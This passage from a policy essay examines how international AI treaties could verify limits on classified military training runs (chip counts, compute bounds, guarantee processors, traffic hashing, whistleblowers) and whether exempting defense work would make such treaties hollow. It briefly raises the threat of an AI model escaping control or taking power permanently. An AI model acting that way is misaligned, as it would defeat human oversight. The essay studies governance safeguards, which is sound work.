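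Inspectors have used similar methods to protect valuable technology. Brazil did not want them to see the centrifuges at its Resende uranium enrichment plant, so it put panels around the machines. In 2004, Brazil and the IAEA agreed on an approach that let inspectors account for the uranium without fully seeing the centrifuges. Inspectors at a data center could similarly measure the electricity going in without reading the files.

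The US version of the Additional Protocol, in force since January 2009, protects secrets much more broadly. It does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to related locations and information. The United States decides when to use this exclusion and can choose managed access instead, but the IAEA cannot require managed access. If the United States uses the exclusion, inspectors lose the chance to get an answer by other means, which Article 7 is meant to preserve.

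The exclusion does limited damage in nuclear law because the NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors are not trying to find out whether it has a secret bomb program. But under an AI treaty that set the same training rules for every party, a military data center could be the place inspectors needed to check.

All five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognizes (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) also accept some voluntary safeguards. Each government offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The IAEA can report on the material at the facilities it selects, but not on the rest of the country's nuclear work. The United States made its offer in 1967, while negotiators were still working on the NPT, partly to answer complaints that inspections would burden only other countries' nuclear industries.

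A voluntary scheme for AI would have a similarly limited use. A ministry could offer one of its less sensitive data centers, and both sides could learn whether the meters worked and whether they leaked secrets. Other parties would learn nothing about the data centers the ministry did not offer.

### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

Nuclear scientists have also tried to automate yes-or-no checks on warheads. A detector can identify the plutonium in a warhead by its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal details of the design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and displays only whether the object meets them.

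In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos National Laboratory, using a closed container that held a plutonium component from a real weapon. The system checked six properties, including whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. The scientists first measured unclassified material with the data visible to show the visitors how the system worked. They then measured the secret component with the barrier in place. The visitors saw only indicator lights, which showed that the component met the criteria.

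The demonstration showed that the method was technically possible, but the two countries never adopted it for inspections. Their related talks with the IAEA ended in 2002. One obstacle is that both sides have to trust the same machine. The host worries that the machine might secretly record the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host might have rigged the lights.

A rule that requires weapons to be absent can avoid some of these difficulties. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes a trial that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held at a former Swiss air defense site on March 8, 2023. The trial simulated an agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases. Inspectors followed procedures modeled on earlier arms control treaties and used two types of radiation measurement to confirm that objects at the site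 were not nuclear. Satellite images supported their work.

The trial showed that inspectors could carry out these procedures at a real site. It was a weaker test of whether a government would let them in, because Switzerland has no nuclear weapons to hide and its armed forces had volunteered the site.

Podvig draws a broader lesson from the New START treaty, which counted the warheads on deployed missiles but required no information about those in storage. The negotiators accepted a less complete limit so that neither side had to reveal its most sensitive information. By the same logic, a limit on computation is easier to combine with secrecy than a limit on a military model's capabilities, because inspectors can estimate computation without using the model.

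### Checking declared data centers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and rule out large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so the defense ministry's run of 15,000 chips for 100 days is well within its scope.

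One proposal combines six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and a violator would have to defeat all of them at once. The technical layers could probably be circumvented today and need substantial research before they are used. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner, but they depend on someone who knows about a violation either choosing to report it or failing to hide it when interviewed.

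Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take a similar view of the technology and emphasize that physical access can often replace it. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. These measures need no new inventions and would show where the chips were, but not what they were computing.

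A data center could keep a register of its work. Inspectors would check a sample of the entries, perhaps by repeating part of the computation, and then see whether the chip time not covered by the register was enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a separate data center that all parties consider secure, but they acknowledge that this would be hard to create. A military user would also object to sending its secret code and data there.

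A simple upper limit requires much less information. In the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, an H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second. If inspectors knew only that the ministry had 15,000 of them running for 100 days, they could calculate:

15,000 × 10^15 × (8.64×10^6) ≈ 1.3×10^26 FLOP

The actual run uses only about 5×10^25 FLOP because chips rarely work at full speed during training. The inspectors would know that the ministry could have passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and roughly how far it could have gone, without seeing any code. The same calculation shows that a site with fewer than about 1,150 of these chips could not pass the threshold in 100 days, even at full speed.

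To protect its most sensitive places, a government could agree to keep large groups of AI chips out of command bunkers and intelligence headquarters. Inspectors would then have little reason to enter them routinely, because a bunker with 200 chips would need more than a year and a half at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. The permitted number of chips would have to fall as chips improved.

However, several small sites might share one training run, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centers. One of their more promising proposals is to limit the speed of a site's outside connections. These could then carry the text going in and out of a finished model, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check this limit without access to any code.

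### Letting only a statement out

A classified data center might stay disconnected from outside networks and release only a short statement that it had followed the rules, the computing equivalent of the indicator lights at Los Alamos. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes hardware that could support this. A small "guarantee processor" would sit with each AI chip and make verifiable claims about what the chip had done, such as that no training run had exceeded 10^25 FLOP. A secure enclosure would protect it from tampering.

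Rival governments would again have to trust the same device. They could design it together and justify every choice to one another. Or each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie also suggest supervising the factories and examining a random sample of finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors who tested one in every thousand would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

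Estimates of when this hardware could be ready differ. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a later estimate of several years. Even once the hardware is ready, a ministry might hesitate to put equipment that a rival helped design inside its most secret computers.

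*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device meant to avoid the need for a chip that all parties trust. The device would sit where a data center connects to the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it.

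The inspectors would receive only the hashes. The data center's owner would keep the original data and could monitor the line to the inspectors to confirm that it carried nothing else. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes at random and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, where software would check it without showing it to the inspectors. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

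The device exists only as a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. They designed it for data centers that answer requests from outside customers, so it would reveal less about a classified site that kept its results inside. It also depends on physical monitoring to confirm that no other connections exist. An intelligence agency would have to store its intercepted messages for later checks and sometimes send them to the secure facility, which many agencies would refuse to do.

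| Method | What other parties would learn | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether they stay there | Could start now | What the chips compute |
| Power and other sensors | Whether reported work roughly matches the chips' activity | Technical problems remain | The purpose of the work |
| Taps between chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips; others need new hardware | Sites without taps |
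| Guarantee processors | A signed statement of compliance | Probably years away | Chips without the processor |
| Traffic fingerprints | Hashes of data entering and leaving | Design only | Work that stays inside |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff disclose | Could start soon | Loyal or frightened staff |

### Hidden data centers

None of the technical methods works at an undeclared site. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest challenge in verifying limits on AI research, because many useful experiments need very few chips. About half of the innovations behind two leading 2024 models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop.

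Violations of a treaty on large training runs would be easier to detect, since a hidden project would need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many staff. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and later check that it was still where its owner had declared it. This would work less well for chips sold before the treaty, which governments would have to find and register.

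Intelligence agencies would look for whatever the register missed. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have protected this work by forbidding each side to interfere with the satellites and other technical means the other uses to check compliance, and an AI treaty could do the same. But a government that discovers a hidden site may not want to reveal how it did so, and other parties may not believe it without the evidence. A right to request a challenge inspection would help, because inspectors could establish the facts for themselves.

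### Domestic substitutes

A government that refuses to admit foreign inspectors could offer its own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A similar agency could employ people with security clearances to examine a classified training run, including its code and data, and tell other parties only whether the run followed the rules. These inspectors could see more than foreign inspectors could, but they would work for the government they were inspecting, so a suspicious rival would give their conclusions little weight.

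Legislatures can provide a check from outside the executive branch, but the rules often limit what they learn. In the United States, special access programs apply extra security to the Defense Department's most sensitive technology. Patell and Guest explain that the secretary of defense can give a program "waived" status, which allows the department to leave information out of its reports. The department then only has to share that information with the chair, the senior member from the other party, the staff director and a security manager on each relevant congressional committee. Similarly, in extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of covert operations abroad to eight congressional leaders.

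Patell and Guest suggest barring waived status for AI-derived military programs as a way to reassure rivals. More members of Congress would then know about a program and could object to it. They also warn that the change might alarm rivals, who could take it as a sign that new weapons were close. An AI treaty could avoid singling out one country by requiring every party to report classified training runs to a full legislative committee. Countries whose legislatures have no real power would report to some other body instead, though the requirement would probably achieve little there.

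Officials could also sign declarations that their programs comply. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different parts of an organization sign them regularly. One model is an American law on company accounts that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their reports and makes false statements a crime. Scher considers such declarations cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A government that had ordered a secret violation would be unlikely to prosecute the people who falsely declared compliance.

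Declarations may do more good by encouraging insiders to report violations. An engineer who knows that a signed statement is false has clear evidence of wrongdoing to report. But in a classified program, telling an outsider may be a crime. The treaty would have to require each government to create a lawful channel for such reports, ideally one that led to the treaty's secretariat and protected both the engineer and their family.

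### A package for the ministry's run

For the defense ministry's classified run of about 5×10^25 FLOP, a treaty could combine several of these methods. Most of them would not need new technology:

- The government lists its large data centers without saying which ones do classified work.
- Before the run, the ministry sends the secretariat a confidential notice with the planned dates and a range for the computation, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.
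- Inspectors count the 15,000 chips under managed access and install meters on the power supply. At full load, the chips alone would draw about 10 megawatts.
- During the run, inspectors make two visits at short notice. The ministry covers screens and labels, and the inspectors choose five of the 20 halls at random.
- When training ends, cleared national inspectors watch the ministry run the treaty's safety tests. They tell the secretariat only whether the model passed.
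- The responsible officials sign a declaration, and a legislative committee receives the full results.
- Other parties can request a challenge inspection if they suspect that the ministry has an undeclared site.

The secretariat would tell the other parties that a notified run had taken place and whether it had met the treaty's conditions. The foreign inspectors would know somewhat more, including which data center the ministry had used, but would have to keep this extra information confidential.

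| Subject | Other parties would learn | They would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The location of every listed data center | Which one did the classified work |
| Size | That the run fell within a broad range | The exact computation or the training method |
| Data | Nothing | What the model learned from |
| Tests | Whether the model passed | Its scores or particular abilities |
| Use | Nothing | Its missions and users |
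| Inspections | How much access the inspectors received | What lay under the covers |

Some of these secrets would be hard to keep. A rival's satellites might see trucks or guards arriving at one of the listed buildings, and an inspector might leak information. The government could reduce the first risk by accepting similar visits at its civilian data centers, so that an inspection would not reveal which site was secret.

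The package would give good evidence about the number of chips but weaker evidence about what they did. The meters would show that the halls had used a lot of power, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if the operator wants to mislead. This matters less when the ministry has already admitted to a large run than it would if the ministry claimed that a similar cluster was only answering questions with a finished model.

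The safety test would be the least convincing part. Foreign governments would have to trust the ministry's own country to test the right model and report the result honestly. Secure hardware could eventually confirm that the tested model was the one the run produced, and an information barrier could release the result directly. Even then, as Scher and Thiergart point out, the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so a genuine pass might not mean the model was safe.

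The ministry would also have to let the government list the building. If it could not accept that, managed access would not help, and other parties would have to rely on chip records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

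## Whether an AI treaty that excludes defense would be hollow

Inspections of a classified data center help only if the treaty covers the data center. Most general AI agreements leave defense out, and a frontier AI treaty might do the same to win over the major military powers. Critics would call such a treaty hollow, meaning that its carve-outs leave the activity that causes the risk largely unconstrained. Their argument has four steps:

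1. The gravest risks come from building and holding very capable models, whoever owns them.
2. A significant share of this work takes place in defense or other state projects, or could move there.
3. Outsiders could not tell exempt work from evasion.
4. Rivals would therefore discount the treaty and keep racing.

Supporters of these claims otherwise disagree widely about AI policy. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt to superintelligence, argue that the main danger is the same whoever owns the AI, and they expect every government to worry about secret projects in other countries. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any treaty because they think great powers will insist on having their own advanced AI, military and civilian AI look the same, and China would cheat. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble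 With AI Safety Treaties*, also expect governments to break their commitments when their security is at stake.

### Which risks depend on the owner

The claim that ownership doesn't change the risk is most convincing for loss of control. A model's behavior emerges from training, and as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can predict with certainty how it will act in situations unlike those it was trained on. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars or terrorism, but not a superintelligent system that took power permanently. A defense ministry would use the same training methods as a company and run the same risk. It might guard its network better, but fewer outside researchers would be looking for faults in its models.

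Misuse depends more on who holds the model. A criminal can rent a commercial model but would have to steal one from a classified network. A treaty that covered only civilian models could still make it harder for terrorists to get help with a biological weapon, but it would do nothing about a government that used its own model to attack another country's power grid.

Accidents concern even people who doubt that AI threatens humanity's survival. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call that threat speculative. They worry that talk of an arms race is leading governments to accept general-purpose models in military systems under weaker safety standards than those engineers developed for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. Excluding defense from a treaty would remove outside testing of systems whose errors can kill. But an army could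 apply strict standards without a treaty, so their concern supports better testing more directly than it supports international inspections.

Limits on frontier training would largely not address harm on the battlefield. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. They also describe an American strike on a school in Iran, in which an algorithm allegedly chose the target from outdated data. A drone can select a target with a small model, and limits on frontier training would not have corrected the outdated data. Rules on the use of weapons deal with these cases more directly.

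Critics sometimes combine the two problems. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mahmood (2026) objected in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that it does not regulate autonomous weapons. That is a real omission, but it would not make a binding treaty on dangerous training runs hollow, as exempting the training runs themselves would.

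### Who owns the computing power

Companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and most of it is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs and production data to estimate where chips end up, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates which companies own them.

| Share of world AI computing power | United States | China |
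|---|---|---|
| Where it has ended up since 2022 | 72% | About 10%, including chips made in China |
| Who owned it at the end of 2025 | Five American companies: 71% | All Chinese companies: just over 5% |
| Owned by armed forces | No separate estimate | No separate estimate |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI found that their combined share had risen from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies' share excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes clear that it does not measure what the Chinese state owns. The American military's chips could be in the category for other owners, so the estimates cannot show how much computing power either country's armed forces have.

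The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public clusters also grew, but more slowly, by a factor of 1.8 a year compared with 2.7 for private ones.

These figures weaken the claim that defense already accounts for much of the work. They are less reassuring about a single secret project, which would need only a tiny share of the total. The defense ministry in the running example uses 15,000 H100 chips, less than 1 percent of the computing power OpenAI used in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate for OpenAI equal to about 1.7 million H100s.

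Smuggling could supply such a project many times over. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total and enough for 44 clusters the size of the ministry's. Most of these chips presumably went to companies, but the estimate shows how many can reach China without the approval of the government that controls their export.

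### State projects and commercial suppliers

There is plenty of evidence of military demand for frontier models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, to describe the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million and funded prototypes for combat, intelligence, logistics and other uses. The Pentagon now runs tools based on those prototypes on classified networks.

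These contracts show the military buying and adapting models, not training its own from scratch. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly confirmed a classified project to train a frontier model from scratch. That is weak evidence that no such project exists, since a government would keep it secret, but the Pentagon has a practical reason to buy. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that relying on one supplier had been a mistake because the leading developer can change from month to month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A ministry that built its own model would run the same risk by relying on a single developer. Some officials already feel behind the public, and one told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems.

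The boundary between company and state is becoming less clear in other ways. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency, wants access to "all" AI models and has a major role in the government's voluntary testing program. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have put $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits into a consortium for the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, leads this US government program for AI in science. A government that wanted a secret training project would already have the contacts and some of the infrastructure, though neither arrangement is such a project.

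An exemption for military development would give companies and governments a reason to use those connections. Based on the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates, the four companies with the 2025 contracts used about 84 percent of the computing power of the five leading American developers. Without Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon, the figure is 64 percent. If having a military customer were enough to qualify for the exemption, most American frontier training could qualify with little change to the work.

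A simple calculation shows why the current military share matters less than the incentive to move. Let *m* be the share of dangerous training that is exempt at first, and *r* the share of the rest that later moves into exempt projects. The treaty then fails to cover

*m* + *r*(1 − *m*)

If the military share of training is 5 percent and no other training moves into defense projects, the treaty doesn't cover 5 percent of the total. If 60 percent of the rest moves, it doesn't cover 62 percent. Nobody knows *r*, the share that would move, which would depend on the wording of the exemption and on how burdensome companies found the treaty. But there is better evidence that work could move into defense projects than that much of it is already there.

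### What outsiders could see

Dodge and Hochberg argue that verification is close to impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could count. This argument is strong against a rule about a model's purpose but weaker against a limit on training runs, because inspectors would only have to estimate the amount of computation.

Outsiders can already estimate the capacity of some sites. Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Trade records can also reveal smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. It is much harder to establish how the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much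 Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers.

A defense exclusion would affect these activities differently.

| Activity | What outsiders can see now | Effect of excluding all defense work |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large data center | Often visible from satellites | The government can call the site military and answer no questions |
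| Acquiring chips | Partly visible in sales and trade records | Military purchases disappear from the treaty's records |
| Training a large model | Mostly hidden without access to the site | Other parties have no notice to compare with the evidence |
| Using a finished model on secret missions | Almost nothing | Little, because outsiders could hardly check it anyway |

The claim that outsiders could not recognize evasion is largely correct for a treaty that broadly excludes defense work. An unreported data center full of AI chips would be suspicious in itself if there were no exclusion, but under a broad one it could be a lawful military site, which could look identical to an illegal civilian one. The claim applies much less to an exclusion for military use alone, because sites, chips and training runs would still be subject to reporting.

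### Whether rivals would keep racing

Arms control offers some support for the prediction that rivals would keep racing. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that states mostly accept limits on weapons of little value to them, as they did in the treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet governments have widely renounced chemical weapons and kept nuclear arsenals because these are so useful politically. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states, in which a violation by one side almost always led the other to violate the rules too. If governments treated every classified program as a likely violation, an AI treaty could collapse in the same way.

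Wars are a harsh test of agreements, however, and in peacetime the United States and the Soviet Union kept several complicated ones that limited some weapons and allowed others. It helped that only two countries had to agree and that each could check much of the other's conduct with its own intelligence. Frontier AI is similar in that two countries have much of the computing power, but each would find it harder to observe what the other is doing.

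Mahmood argues that past treaties between two rivals worked only when the rivals were roughly equal, or when the weaker one decided it could not catch up. Some American policymakers want a two-year lead over China before they negotiate. A defense exclusion would probably make that imbalance harder for China to accept, because the country with the most computing power would also have the most computing power to move into exempt work.

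A treaty that excludes defense can fail to stop an AI race and still be better than no treaty, since governments are already racing. The exclusion would make matters worse only if it moved development to places with less oversight, or persuaded governments and voters that they had dealt with the danger when they had not.

### The 1963 test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. Fallout revealed explosions in the air, but a small underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore banned underground tests only if their radioactive debris crossed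 a border, and it needed no inspectors.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty clearly reduced fallout. The worldwide average radiation dose from nuclear testing peaked that year and has since fallen by more than 90 percent, even though France and China never joined and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did much less to slow the arms race than to reduce fallout. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, most of them after the treaty. American military leaders had made an active underground testing program a condition of their support. Weapons laboratories went on to develop warheads compact enough for one missile to carry several. Once fallout declined, the public had less reason to demand a complete ban, which governments did not finish negotiating until 1996.

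The 1963 test ban's exemption for underground tests worked because the earth contained most of the harm that the treaty was meant to prevent. If an AI treaty excluded defense, classified networks would have to contain the harm. A classified network might keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it could not be relied on to contain a model that was good at breaking into computers. The 1963 negotiators also exempted the tests they could not reliably detect. A defense exclusion would go further by exempting even huge data centers that satellites can see.

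### The non-proliferation treaty

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its parties into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, may keep their weapons. All others must forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, those states get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

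In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons program also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons. But the treaty gave inspectors a legal basis for their work, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

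The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the exempt states from competing. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all American or Soviet. The number has since fallen to around 12,000, mainly because of other agreements and the end of the Cold War. India refused to join because the treaty had two classes of member, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

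This exemption is easy to apply because it names the states that benefit. If inspectors found a bomb in Japan, they wouldn't have to ask whether it was for civilian or military use. An AI treaty could copy this by exempting the United States and China and binding everyone else. Such a treaty might slow the spread of frontier models, but it would exempt the two countries that have received about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power since 2022. If the aim were to prevent any developer from losing control of a model, the treaty would not cover most of the likely sources of the problem.

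### The biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no military exemption. Like the chemical weapons treaty, it restricts materials according to their purpose and quantity, so an army may develop vaccines but may not stockpile anthrax for bombs. The treaty has no inspectors. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes.

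The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. It created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed the scale of the program, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

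A treaty can be hollow even without a carve-out. The Soviet government hid banned biological weapons work under a civilian label, whereas critics of a defense exclusion expect governments to pass off civilian work as military. A ban on all dangerous AI training would have the same weakness if nobody could check compliance, and a secret training run would not release a substance like anthrax that outsiders could trace.

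The case gives less support to the claim that rivals always keep racing. The United States ended its offensive program in 1969 and did not restart it after publicly voicing suspicion of a Soviet violation in 1980. American leaders had concluded that they did not need germ weapons because they had nuclear ones. Today's leaders are unlikely to think the same of advanced AI. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, later wrote that its scientists had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, or at least removed it as an excuse.

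### The case against any treaty

Skeptics argue that a treaty would bind some countries much more tightly than others. In the United States, courts, journalists and employees make it hard for the government to ignore the law. Dodge and Hochberg expect the Chinese Communist Party to accept the benefits of a treaty while making sure that Chinese developers do not obey it. They cite the Soviet record and German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about but did not punish. McBride and Thierer add that monitoring might require access to models, data and code, which governments and companies would refuse to give. They also expect advanced models to become cheaper to train, which would increase the number of developers to monitor.

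The argument about unequal compliance is persuasive against a treaty with no inspections, as the Soviet germ program showed. It also suggests that a defense exclusion would protect the United States less than its supporters might hope, because China could relabel its projects as defense more quietly than the United States could. But the alternative proposed by the skeptics Dodge and Hochberg, a US policy of denying China advanced chips, has a similar problem, since they concede that current controls leak. A government that can track chips well enough to enforce an embargo can also use that information to verify a treaty, and if it can't track them that well, neither policy will work well.

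### The case for a ban without exemptions

Advocates of a total ban start from the claim that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. If that is true, choosing a more responsible builder does not help. An exemption would also be hard to defend politically. A government that considers training beyond some limit too dangerous for a company has to explain why it is safe for an army, and if it is safe for the army, other countries will want to do it too.

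Scher and colleagues also doubt that restraint by only some countries would provide much time. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. Their draft therefore aims to include every country and would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

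A low ceiling is also more likely to stay safe as AI advances. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP. The ministry's 15,000 chips could do that much computation in about eight days, and better methods will produce more capable models from a run of that size. A generous allowance for military training could therefore become dangerous even if the treaty's text stayed the same.

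If the risk of extinction is even close to the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues consider plausible, the case against exempting military development is very strong. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower might reasonably prefer a looser treaty that governments would sign. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that it could expose sensitive information and sacrifice useful technology. Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but a ban on training more powerful models is a different proposal, since an army could keep using existing ones.

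### Which exclusions defeat which goals

Whether a defense exclusion makes a treaty hollow depends on what the treaty is for and what exactly it exempts.

| What the treaty exempts | Preventing loss of control | Keeping dangerous models from criminals | Slowing a race between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, single-task military systems | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Military use of models that have passed the treaty's tests | Mostly survives, if the tests are good | Mostly survives | Partly survives, because rivals still know about large runs |
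| Military use of untested models | Seriously weakened | Survives unless someone steals or releases a model | Partly survives |
| All military development | Defeated | Weakened, especially if companies can claim the exemption | Defeated |
| All development in the United States and China | Defeated | Weakened, but other countries remain covered | Defeated between the two leaders |

The Council of Europe's convention can still achieve much of its purpose despite its exclusions. Similar exclusions would weaken a treaty on catastrophic risk more, because a single exempt project could cause the catastrophe.

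Exempting all military development would defeat the goal of preventing loss of control, even if no company moved its work under the exemption. The treaty could still make an accident somewhat less likely by covering commercial training, which now uses most of the computing power. But it could not assure anyone that the most dangerous projects were under control, and each government would have to plan for what its rivals might be training in secret.
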